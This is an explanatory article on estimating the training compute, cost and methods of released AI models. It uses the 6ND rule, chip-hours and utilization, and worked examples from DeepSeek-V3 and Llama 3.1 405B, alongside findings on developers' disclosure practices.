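# Inferring the training compute, cost and methods of released AI models

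## What is being estimated, and what a release reveals

When a company releases an AI model, it often doesn't disclose how much computing it used in training, what that computing cost, or what training methods it used. Outside analysts try to infer these from what the company does release. Some companies provide the model's full weights and a technical report listing chips and hours, while others only publish prices and let people query the model. A good estimate should be within a factor of three of the true value, but a poor one may be off by a factor of thirty.

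### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a piece of text about as long as a word or part of one. The program multiplies and adds numbers called parameters in a fixed pattern to turn the tokens so far into a probability for every possible next token. A model's size is its number of parameters, which can be hundreds of billions in large models.

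Training sets the model's parameters. In pre-training, the long first stage, the developer runs text through the network, often trillions of tokens. At each step the software compares the network's prediction with the token that followed, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. The average prediction error, called the loss, falls as training continues. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes the loss as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text.

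A raw pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training teaches it to do both. Developers train it on worked examples (supervised fine-tuning) and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. According to Kaplan, this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave like helpful and honest assistants, among other things. Developers may also train a model on text that another model wrote, which is called distillation. The other model can be their own or a competitor's, and distilling a competitor's model has been controversial.

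Training consists of arithmetic, so the natural unit for measuring it is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. Meta reported a pre-training budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its Llama 3.1 model, which is 38 followed by 24 zeros.

The compute needed per token grows with the number of parameters the token passes through. In older designs, each token passes through all of them. A mixture-of-experts model has many parallel blocks, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token, so a model with 600 billion parameters might use only 40 billion at a time. Training compute depends on these 40 billion active parameters, and an estimate based on all 600 billion would be 15 times too high.

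Developers train models on specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs). A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour, so two thousand chips running for thirty days use 1.44 million GPU-hours. Chips never sustain their advertised peak speed, because they spend time waiting for memory and for one another. The share of peak speed they achieve is called utilization. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, reports in its methods guide *Estimation* that large training runs typically reach 30–50%. An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so at 30% utilization it performs roughly 10¹⁸ operations in an hour.

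### Compute, cost and method

Analysts infer three things that people often confuse: training compute, cost and method. Training compute is the number of operations used in training. Cost is the money spent, which also depends on utilization and the price of a GPU-hour, so a cheap run may reflect little computing or just cheap chips. Method describes which training stages the developer used, on what data, which earlier model it started from, and whether it used another model's outputs.

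To interpret a compute figure, one needs to know which training stages it covers. Epoch AI counts pre-training, including that of any base model the new model builds on, and records fine-tuning in a separate column. Other analysts add post-training to the total, which may make a trivial or substantial difference. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, which relied heavily on reinforcement learning, Epoch AI could only estimate that the extra training took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the base model.

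A larger gap separates the final training run from development compute. The final run produced the released model. Development compute also includes smaller experiments, failed runs, synthetic data generation and models the company never released. Analysts mostly count the final run because researchers seldom report anything else. *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), an early survey of training compute, gives this reason in a footnote.

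*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of three companies' spending on research and development compute went to final training runs. The share was 9.6% of roughly $5 billion at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai. The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had just listed in Hong Kong, come from listing documents. OpenAI's total is less certain because Epoch AI built it from press reports of papers shown to investors, which included projections for the last quarter, and had to assume the number of years over which the company spread its research spending.

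The numerators are estimates too. About 40% of MiniMax's numerator comes from a single video model whose training cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding that model's family lowers the company's share to about 12%. Denain and Wu also measured shares of spending, and because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a final run does, the final run's share of computing operations is probably higher than its share of spending.

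No fixed multiplier converts the cost of a final training run into the total cost of development. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports cost breakdowns published by two companies, and they differ sharply. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, of which the final pre-training run took $2 million. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, put the cost of its model at $7–8 million, with $6 million going to compute and about $1.5 million to research and development. Someone estimating total cost from the price of a final run therefore has to find out, or guess, what kind of developer paid for it. Much of the dispute over the stated cost of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, arose because readers mistook the cost of the final run for the whole development budget.

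### What each kind of release reveals

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. An analyst can determine the model's exact size and architecture from the downloaded file, but not how many tokens it was trained on. The file is the same size whether the network was trained on one trillion tokens or fifteen trillion. The analyst needs a technical report for the token count, and the report may also give the chips used and the hours they ran. A few developers also release training code and data. With a closed model, outsiders can only send queries and observe the answers, the speed and the price.

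| | Downloadable weights | Technical report | Training code and data | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total and active parameters | Exact | Usually stated | Exact | Inferred from answers, speed and price |
| Training tokens | Absent | Usually stated | Stated and open to checking | Absent |
| Chips and GPU-hours | Absent | Sometimes stated | Often stated in part | Absent |
| Total FLOP | Absent | Occasionally stated, seldom with the method of measurement | Seldom stated, but possible to calculate | Absent |
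| Cost | Absent | Rarely stated | Rarely stated | Absent |
| Method | Resemblance to earlier models | Stages described, data sources often vague | Largely visible | Traces in the answers |

The column for a closed model covers what outsiders can learn from the product itself. Developers could publish more, but mostly do not. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of transparency, nine of them about compute. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used in their final training run. Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Midjourney met none of the nine compute indicators, and the models with the highest outside estimates of training compute came from the most secretive developers. Companies can also stop disclosing, as AI21 Labs did when it reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP for the study's 2024 edition but gave no figure for 2025.

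The leading companies have since disclosed slightly more. Late in 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic published the trend in their pre-training loss, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how the company allocates its computing. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, relays a more useful statement that most of Anthropic's models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training. A reply to the post points out that the claim covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest may well have used more. The claim also doesn't name the models or give a figure for any one of them. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, found no leading model whose maker had reported its training compute directly, and almost none from the past year for which outsiders had managed even a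 rough estimate.

### How disclosure changes from one release to the next

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, October 2026) tested whether open-weight developers' reports improve with practice. Islam and Zaman took 41 releases from 17 model families, 27 of them open-weight and 14 with training code and data as well, and checked the official documents for each against 24 of the transparency index's indicators, looking only at pre-training. ChatGPT made a first pass through the documents, and both authors then checked every decision.

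The open-weight releases met 5.2 of the 24 requirements on average and the fully open ones 16.1. Part of that gap is built in, because releasing code and data both defines the second group and earns it points. The individual indicators are more useful to an estimator:

| Requirement met | Open-weight (of 27) | With code and data (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the training data | 23 | 14 |
| Type and number of chips | 9 | 10 |
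| Who supplied the computing | 6 | 11 |
| Earlier models it derives from | 8 | 9 |
| Duration and chip-hours | 1 | 1 |
| Compute of the final run | 0 | 2 |

The bottom rows understate how much usable information developers release. A developer earned credit for compute only if it explained how it measured or estimated the number, so Llama 3.1 scored zero despite its published budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its GPU-hours, both of which an analyst could use. The top row shows that most open-weight developers state the size of their training data, which is enough for a decent estimate of training compute when combined with a parameter count from the weights.

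Islam and Zaman then compared each release with the one before it, across 24 pairs in ten model families. The score fell in 11 pairs, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Across all pairs, releases lost credit for 38 items and gained it for 28. On compute alone, there were ten losses and six gains. Even when the score stayed the same, the items that earned credit could change. The fully open OLMo 3 scored 17, the same as OLMo 2, but no longer met the requirement on final-run compute.

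DeepSeek's scores fell from 6 for each of its first three entries to 5 for V3, 4 for V3.2 and 3 for V4-Flash. V3 gained credit for naming its chips, but V3.2 lost it. With V4-Flash, the company also lost the credit it had earned for stating which earlier models the new one derives from, information that anyone trying to establish how it trained the model would want.

Islam and Zaman carried earlier information forward only where the later release stated that it still applied, so a loss here can occur without anyone withdrawing a document. An estimator should be just as strict about filling a gap in one report with a number from its predecessor. The sample probably makes disclosure across the field look better than it is, because a release normally needed a technical report to be included and closed models were excluded. The second author worked from the first author's decisions, so the study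 offers no independent measure of how reliable the scoring is.

### Who uses the estimates

Epoch AI maintains the main public collection of estimates, with more than 3,700 models, and much of the discussion about the growth of AI computing relies on it. Each entry has a 90% interval, a range meant to contain the true value nine times in ten, and is graded as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or about 31. GPT-4 has the loosest grade because its estimate depends on secondhand reports of its hardware and training time. Regulators need the estimates because some laws attach duties to models above a set amount of training compute. Governments use them to judge how close a rival country's developers have come and what it took to get there. The judgement of what it took depends heavily on how spending is split between final training runs and development. Denain and Wu point out that if most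 of the money goes on finding out what works, a follower who learns this from the leader could match the result for a fraction of the price.

In practice an analyst starts with the firmest evidence. If the parameter and token counts are public, the analyst first counts the training operations, then checks the result against a second estimate from the reported chips and hours. The size of a closed model has to be inferred from its answers, speed and price. If the developer has published no training figures, the analyst must estimate compute from test scores and what is known about the developer's hardware. It makes sense to estimate cost only after estimating compute, and DeepSeek-V3 is the obvious case to try. Inferring methods takes other kinds of evidence, both to detect a reused model and to judge whether a developer trained on a rival's outputs. The legal thresholds come last because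 any error in the earlier steps carries over into the judgment of whether a model crossed one.

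## Counting training operations from model size and data

An analyst who knows a model's parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on can estimate its pre-training compute with one multiplication:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Researchers write this estimate as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For most language models, the result is within a few tens of percent of a fuller count, a much smaller error than the factor of three that Epoch AI allows for its best-graded entries.

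### Where the six comes from

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is multiplying a list of numbers by a grid of parameters. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 2,000 outputs has two million parameters, one for each pairing of an input with an output. To process a token, the chip multiplies each parameter by its input and adds the product to a running total for its output. That is two operations per parameter, so running one token through a model with N parameters (the forward pass) takes about 2N operations.

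The software then works backwards through the layers to calculate how to change the parameters. At each layer it calculates how the prediction error depends on the layer's parameters, which it needs to adjust them, and on the layer's inputs, which it needs to continue to the layer before. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass through that layer. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* therefore puts the backward pass at twice the forward pass, or 4N operations per token, for a total of 6N. Changing the parameters adds almost nothing, because the software does it once per batch and a batch can hold millions of tokens.

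Some papers and measuring tools count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. Chip makers usually count them as two in their advertised speeds, and so does Epoch AI, so an analyst has to double any figure given in "multiply-adds".

The rule also assumes that every parameter does arithmetic once per token. The embedding table, which converts each token into a list of numbers, is an exception because the software only looks up a row in it. Counting it inflates the estimate most in small models. For the original Transformer of 2017, with 213 million parameters, Epoch AI added up the operations layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. 6ND gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, which is 38% too high, mainly because 62 million of the parameters are in embedding tables. In a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, the same error is below 1%.

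*Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) estimates the training emissions of 5,227 widely downloaded models. For the language models among them, it uses a multiplier of 6 and reports that the value typically falls between 5 and 8.

When a developer has published enough to count operations, Epoch AI prefers this method to one based on chips and hours, because the hardware method usually requires guessing utilization.

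### Reading the parameter count from a configuration

Released weights come with a configuration file listing the number of layers and their widths, which is enough to recompute the parameter count. Recomputing it is useful even when the developer states the total, because it shows which parameters contribute to the training operations.

Each layer of a standard model has an attention block, where each token draws on information from the tokens before it, and a feed-forward block, which then processes each token separately. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the Llama 3.1 models, gives the largest one 126 layers and a width of 16,384. Its attention block uses two 16,384 × 16,384 matrices, for queries and outputs, and two 16,384 × 1,024 matrices, for keys and values, which together hold 0.57 billion parameters per layer. The feed-forward block has three 16,384 × 53,248 matrices,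 which hold 2.62 billion. Multiplying the sum by 126 gives 401.6 billion. Two token tables, one for input and one for output, add 2.1 billion each. The total is 405.8 billion, in line with the 405 billion in the model's name.

A mixture-of-experts model takes one more step. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), 58 of the model's 61 layers replace the feed-forward block with 257 small ones, called experts. One of them processes every token, and a router picks eight of the other 256. Each expert has three grids of 7,168 × 2,048, or 44 million parameters. The first three layers have ordinary feed-forward blocks, whose width *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast chips can run language models, lists as 18,432. The parameters then add up as follows, in billions:

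| Part of DeepSeek-V3 | Stored | Doing arithmetic for one token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts (58 layers) | 656.5 | 23.0 |
| Attention (61 layers) | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Ordinary feed-forward blocks (3 layers) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Token tables | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Routers | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 671.0 | 36.6 |

DeepSeek reports 671 billion total parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The experts hold 98% of the parameters, but each token passes through only nine of the 257 experts in each layer. The other 248 add no operations for that token in the forward or backward pass, so N in the formula must be the active parameter count.

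*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives a third parameter count, 685 billion, because it adds up the downloaded files, which include a 14-billion-parameter module that DeepSeek trained to predict one token further ahead. Most of that module also consists of experts that any given token doesn't use, and by the same arithmetic it adds roughly 4% to the operations per token during training.

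### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Meta pre-trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta's own figure is also 3.8 × 10²⁵. The match is so close that Meta probably used the same formula. If so, the match confirms the inputs but is little evidence that the formula is accurate.

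By this count, Llama took between 11 and 12 times as much compute as V3. An analyst who used V3's total parameters would get 6.0 × 10²⁵ operations and conclude that V3 took more compute than Llama.

Figures from DeepSeek's engineers provide a better test of the rule. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts V3's training compute at 250 billion operations per token for sequences of 4,096 tokens. The rule gives 6 × 37 billion, or 222 billion. At 250 billion per token, pre-training comes to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 13% above the rule's estimate. Nearly all of the difference comes from attention.

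### Corrections and their size

For each token, attention scores every earlier token and combines their information according to the scores. These steps use no parameters, so 6ND leaves them out. In V3, each pair of tokens takes about 5 million operations in the forward pass across all layers. A token in a 4,096-token sequence has 2,048 predecessors on average, which makes 10 billion operations, or 31 billion with the backward pass. Adding that 31 billion to 6 × 36.6 billion gives 250 billion operations per token, the figure Zhao and colleagues report.

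For Llama 3.1 405B, the same correction adds only about 2% at that length, and 4% at the 8,192 tokens that Meta used for most of pre-training. Llama's attention takes about 8 million operations per pair, more than V3's, but its other arithmetic is 11 times V3's. The correction therefore matters most for models with few active parameters that are trained on long sequences.

The number of attention operations per token grows in proportion to sequence length. At 128,000 tokens, V3 needs about 1.2 trillion operations per token in total, nearly five times as many as at 4,096. Developers limit the extra compute by training on long sequences only briefly, near the end. DeepSeek ran 1,000 steps with 1,920 sequences of 32,000 tokens each and another 1,000 steps with 480 sequences of 128,000, or about 126 billion tokens altogether. The 6ND estimate for this stage is 2.8 × 10²² FLOP. Including attention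 raises it to about 10²³ FLOP, almost four times as much but only around 3% of pre-training.

Newer designs need their own formulas for counting attention operations. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) sets out the operations of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in which a token attends in full only to the nearest 128 tokens and to the rest through compressed summaries. Applying V3's formula to such a model would greatly overstate the operations needed for long sequences.

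**Repeated and unused data.** D is the number of tokens processed in training, counting repeats. A developer who goes through a five-trillion-token dataset three times has trained on 15 trillion tokens. Developers also often describe a dataset larger than the part they used. DatologyAI's *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026) describes models trained on one trillion tokens sampled at random from that dataset, so using the number in the title would make the estimate 20 times too high.

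If a report gives the number of training steps and the batch size in tokens, multiplying them gives the number of tokens used in training. In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) describe a small mathematics model and a data mixture of 346 billion tokens. They trained the model for about 449,000 steps of 524,000 tokens each, or 235 billion tokens in total, which agrees with the 236 billion they say the run consumed.

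**Extra training stages.** Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 800 billion tokens of progressively longer sequences. Its report describes this stage in one place as following the 15.6 trillion tokens and in another as part of pre-training, so it isn't clear whether that total includes the 800 billion. If it doesn't, the stage adds 5% by the 6ND rule and at most another 3–4% for attention. Supervised fine-tuning follows the same rule and usually involves far fewer tokens. V3's post-training took 0.2% of the GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported, although some of the examples came from another DeepSeek model, R1. Whether to count a teacher model's compute depends on the purpose of the estimate.

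When a model is built on a reused base model, leaving out the base model's pre-training, which Epoch AI includes in its totals, can cause a far larger error than skipping any of the other corrections here. Prignano and colleagues chart the training compute of their model and others, and the point for MiniCPM5 2B covers only one trillion tokens of a middle training stage. The rule gives 1.2 × 10²² FLOP for that stage, which excludes all the earlier pre-training. They mark the gap with an arrow, but someone copying the number into a spreadsheet would lose the warning.

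### Counting reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning takes compute both to generate answers and to train on them. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or 2N operations. Training on it takes the usual 6N. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on hard problems, keeps the two apart:

compute per round = 2N × tokens generated + 6N × tokens trained on

If the developer trains on every generated token exactly once, the total is 8N operations per token. Many setups also run each answer through a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model, to keep the new version from drifting too far from it. This adds a forward pass, so Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, count 10N with a reference model and 8N without.

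*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) calculates the training compute for a method called LUFFY, applied to a model of about seven billion parameters. For each question, the model writes seven answers averaging 2,200 tokens, which takes 8.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP at 8N per token. It also trains on one solution written by a stronger model, which adds 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP at 6N per token because the model doesn't have to generate it. With 128 questions per step and 500 steps, the run takes 6.65 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Pre-training a model of that size on one trillion tokens would take about 600 times as much.

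The flat 8N or 10N fails when developers discard many of the answers. They often do this because a question that the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, teaches it little. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), a study of predicting whether AI agents will succeed at a task, generation made up 89% of the operations because so many attempts were dropped before the update. Under the formula above, that is about 24 generated tokens for every token trained on. Meta's post-training of Llama 3 had a similar imbalance, although it used a simpler method than reinforcement learning. The model generated 10 to 30 answers for each prompt, and Meta kept the best. If the answers were of similar length, generating them took three to ten times as much compute as training once on the one kept.

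Published totals for reinforcement learning may leave out generation. *Planner-R1* (2025), which trains small models to plan with tools, counts only the parameter updates because the training software didn't record the operations for generation or the reference model. By the flat rule, such a count misses 40% of the total, and more if the developer discarded answers.

To estimate the compute used for reinforcement learning, an outsider therefore needs the number of steps, the questions per step, the answers per question, their average length and the share discarded. There is no standard percentage to use instead. Shen and colleagues trained small chess-playing models with many splits of compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning. For their 20-million-parameter model, the optimal share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew.

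### When the token count is missing

The compute estimate is proportional to the number of training tokens, D, so a threefold error in D produces a threefold error in compute. If D is unknown, it can't be determined from the model's weights.

Prignano and colleagues had no token count for Qwen3.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, so they assumed the 36 trillion tokens reported for its predecessor, Qwen3. For the nine-billion-parameter version, this gives 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They label the assumption and draw arrows toward the larger budgets implied by claims about the whole family, which they say are not verified bounds. Applying the Qwen3 figure to a particular Qwen3 model also involves some guesswork, because a figure reported for a family may not hold for each member. DatologyAI used 36 trillion for every size of Qwen3.

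An earlier model's token count can be a very poor estimate of its successor's. Meta trained Llama 2 on 1.8 trillion tokens and the largest Llama 3.1 model on 15.6 trillion. An analyst who used the Llama 2 figure for Llama 3.1 405B would have estimated its training compute at 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, too low by a factor of almost nine.

Guessing the token count from the size of the model works no better:

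| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| DatologyAI 8B | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 125 |
| DatologyAI 3B | 3 billion | 1 trillion | 333 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion active | 14.8 trillion | 400 |
| LFM-2.5-1.2B | 1.2 billion | 28 trillion | 23,000 |

Researchers have worked out which ratio of training data to model size gives the best model for a fixed amount of training compute, and Meta followed such a calculation for its 405-billion-parameter model. But smaller models are cheaper to run, so developers often train them on far more data than that ratio gives. Meta says it did this with its smaller Llama 3 models.

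How accurate an assumed token count needs to be depends on how the estimate is used. Prignano and colleagues claim that their model matches others trained with 10 to 1,000 times more compute. They estimate its training compute at 1.71 × 10²¹ FLOP, excluding reinforcement learning. The estimate for the nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, which assumes 36 trillion training tokens, is about 1,100 times higher. Even if that token count were nine times the true number, the gap would still exceed a factor of 100. The same assumption would be useless for ranking two models with similar compute, or for deciding whether a model had crossed a legal threshold only twice as high as its estimate.

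Wang and colleagues had to fill such gaps on a large scale. Of the 4,387 language-model entries in their sample, 3,053 disclosed little beyond a parameter count, or nothing usable. They estimated emissions for these from the pattern among better-documented models. To test the method, they hid information that developers had disclosed, and 90% of the resulting estimates stayed within about a factor of two. Across 292 models with published emissions, and after removing the most extreme errors, their estimates were within a factor of two for 74%. Emissions also depend on the chips and the electricity supply, so not all of that error comes from the operation count. The first test probably makes the method look more accurate than the second does, partly because it hides data from developers who report well, and those who publish no token count may train quite differently.

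## Estimating compute from chips and hours, and checking the two methods against each other

If a developer reports its hardware, an analyst can estimate training compute from the amount of arithmetic the chips could have done in the time:

training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed is the chip's advertised number of operations per second. The formula doesn't use the parameter count or the token count, so it works for models whose makers published neither.

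In its methods guide, Epoch AI applies the formula to ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model that generates pictures. OpenAI wrote that one version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning 2,500 days of work by a single Nvidia V100 chip. The V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI assumed 30% utilization:

2,500 × 86,400 × (125 × 10¹²) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

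OpenAI supplied only the chip and the number of days. Epoch AI guessed the utilization and the 16-bit format, reasoning that a large company would have used that format in 2020. The terms are multiplied together, so if the true utilization was 50%, the run took 1.35 × 10²² FLOP and the estimate is 40% too low.

### Chip-hours and chip type

Even estimates based on chip-hours can go wrong, because analysts can easily take the wrong number from a report. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a cluster of 24,000 H100s, of which Meta used at most 16,384 to pre-train its 405-billion-parameter model. An estimate based on the whole cluster would be about 50% too high. The report also includes a log of failures over 54 days, which a reader could mistake for the length of the run, but the GPU-hours Meta published amount to 78 days on 16,384 chips. Meta's servers hold eight GPUs each, so mistaking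 the number of servers for the number of chips would give an estimate one-eighth of the correct figure.

When the developer doesn't name the chip, Epoch AI infers it from the institution and the year. For example, it assumes that Google used its own current-generation TPU chips. Guessing the wrong generation can cause a large error in the compute estimate, since an H100 has about eight times the 16-bit peak speed of a V100.

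Estimates also need to account for variants of the same chip. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia altered to comply with American export rules. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek report that Nvidia cut the bandwidth of the links between chips in a server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second and reduced the speed of 64-bit arithmetic, which language models don't use. The 16-bit peak speed used in the formula stayed the same, but the slower links can lower utilization. Nvidia also sells these chips in two physical forms, SXM modules and slower PCIe cards, and analysts have disagreed about which DeepSeek had.

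### Number format

A chip can store each number in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to multiply and move, so a chip has a separate peak speed for each format. Nvidia gives the H100 a peak of 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,979 trillion in 8-bit. An analyst who uses the wrong peak with the same utilization gets a compute estimate that is off by a factor of two. Nvidia also advertises doubled speeds for calculations in which half of the parameters are zero. Ordinary training doesn't zero out parameters this way, so the right figure is the one labelled "dense".

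The number format can matter more on older chips. MedBERT, a model for medical data, trained for a week on one V100, but its developers didn't report the format or whether they used the chip's specialised matrix units. Epoch AI puts the resulting uncertainty at a factor of four, enough to lower the estimate from its best grade to the second-best.

The number format affects only the peak speed. Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one, although the 8-bit operation takes less hardware and time.

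### Utilization

Utilization is usually the input analysts have to guess. In a study of what has driven the growth of training compute, Epoch AI had utilization estimates for only 22 models. Among these, utilization rose by about 10% a year.

A wrong guess about utilization causes only a limited error if the training run was typical. An analyst who assumes 40% when the true figure is within Epoch AI's usual range of 30–50% will overestimate compute by at most a third or underestimate it by at most a fifth. For this reason, Epoch AI still gives its best grade to estimates in which utilization is the only assumption.

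Some runs fall outside the range. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, reports an average of 558 trillion operations per second on each H100, or 56% of the 16-bit peak. Assuming 30% for those runs would give little more than half the true compute. The study also cites a practical limit of 794.5 trillion operations per second for multiplying matrices on an H100, about 80% of the peak. Reported figures that imply 90% utilization therefore almost certainly contain an error.

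Published utilization figures differ in whether they count recomputed operations. To save memory, developers sometimes discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass, which raises the chips' work from the 6N operations per token that the model needs to as many as 8N. Model FLOP utilization excludes the recomputation, so it gives an estimate comparable with 6ND. A figure that includes it can make the estimate up to a third higher. Meta avoided this problem in most of Llama 3's pre-training by keeping all the intermediate results.

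### DeepSeek-V3's hours against its operation count

If a developer has reported a model's size, the amount of training data and the GPU-hours used, an analyst can check the two methods against each other by calculating the implied utilization. This is the operation count, estimated from the model's size and data, divided by the number of operations the chips could have performed in those hours at peak speed. If the result is far outside the normal range, at least one of the reported numbers is wrong or covers something different from what the analyst assumed.

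DeepSeek reported 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours for V3, split into three stages. The operation counts below include attention, and the last column uses the 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Tokens | Operations | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | 14.8 trillion | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 39% |
| Training on longer sequences | 119,000 | 126 billion | 1.05 × 10²³ | 25% |
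| Post-training | 5,000 | Not stated | Unknown | Unknown |
| Total | 2,788,000 | | | |

A quicker version of the check takes the 6ND count of 3.3 × 10²⁴ and divides it by all the hours:

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2.788 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 33%

This is slightly too low because the operation count covers only pre-training, while the hours include DeepSeek's other stages. Using only the pre-training hours raises the result to 35%, and adding attention to the operation count raises it to 39%.

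Zhao and colleagues measured 38.9% of peak speed when training V3 on 2,048 chips. They also give 43.7% for the same training, which includes attention scores between each token and the tokens after it, although the model doesn't use those scores. Percentages from 33% to 44% can therefore all describe V3's training against the same peak speed, and all are ordinary.

For the stage with longer sequences, the 6ND rule alone gives a utilization of only 7%, so an analyst might wrongly suspect that the 119,000 hours included unreported work. Counting attention raises the estimate to 25%. That is still lower than in pre-training, but long sequences are harder to spread efficiently over many chips. For post-training there is no token count to check, but at the pre-training speed, 5,000 hours would be enough to train on about 28 billion tokens.

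The agreement in the pre-training row is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhao and colleagues report a speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips, which works out at 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. Multiplying that by V3's 14.8 trillion tokens gives 2,664,000 GPU-hours, exactly the number DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek therefore probably calculated the hours from its measured speed and token count instead of adding them up from a log. If so, the hours are not independent evidence of how many tokens V3 was trained on, and they leave out any time the chips spent idle between failures and restarts.

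The remaining testable figure is the speed, about 385 trillion operations per second on each chip. Other developers have matched or beaten it on similar hardware. Meta reports 380 to 430 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B, and *Deep Ignorance* reports 558 trillion. Anyone with enough H800s could also measure it directly using V3's published configuration.

### Why the 8-bit peak gives a lower percentage

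DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplication in 8-bit arithmetic, which was new for a large open-weight model. Its chips therefore had a higher speed limit than the 16-bit peak used above. The operations and the hours don't change when an analyst switches to the 8-bit peak, so the percentage has to fall. Published 8-bit peaks for the H800 differ too, depending on the form of chip. For V3's pre-training, the choices give:

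| Peak speed, operations per second | Utilization by 6ND | Utilization with attention |
|---|---|---|
| 9.89 × 10¹⁴ (16-bit, SXM) | 35% | 39% |
| 1.5 × 10¹⁵ (8-bit, PCIe) | 23% | 26% |
| 1.979 × 10¹⁵ (8-bit, SXM) | 17% | 19% |

Epoch AI used the middle row in an early 2025 analysis of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on V3. It assumed PCIe cards and got 23%. Zhao and colleagues later described the chips as SXM modules, so the bottom row is the right one for an 8-bit comparison. Neither peak fits V3 exactly, because DeepSeek kept some of the calculations in 16-bit form.

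Epoch AI judged DeepSeek's figures plausible and found no sign of underreporting. If anything, it thought the hours were high for a model of this design, which it explained by the traffic between chips that a mixture-of-experts model creates. V3's experts are spread over many chips, so in each of 58 layers, each token has to be sent, as a list of 7,168 numbers, to eight experts that are mostly on other chips. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, this comes to about 10²⁰ bytes. If all of it went over the network between servers, at 50 gigabytes per second for each chip, sending it would take more than 11 days. The results then have to travel back, and the backward pass needs the same traffic again. Epoch AI estimated that communication could easily have taken longer than the whole 55-day run.

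DeepSeek avoided most of that delay. Its software sends data for one batch while the chips calculate another, and it sends tokens to the experts in 8-bit form, which halves the outgoing traffic by Epoch AI's calculation. The router also picks each token's experts from at most four servers. One copy of the token crosses the slow network to each server, and faster links inside the server carry it to the experts. But communication still occupies up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip. Zhao and colleagues' timings also show chips waiting for one another during 2.1 seconds of each 19.9-second training step. These delays would remain even if 8-bit arithmetic doubled the chips' peak speed, so the run as a whole would speed up by less than that.

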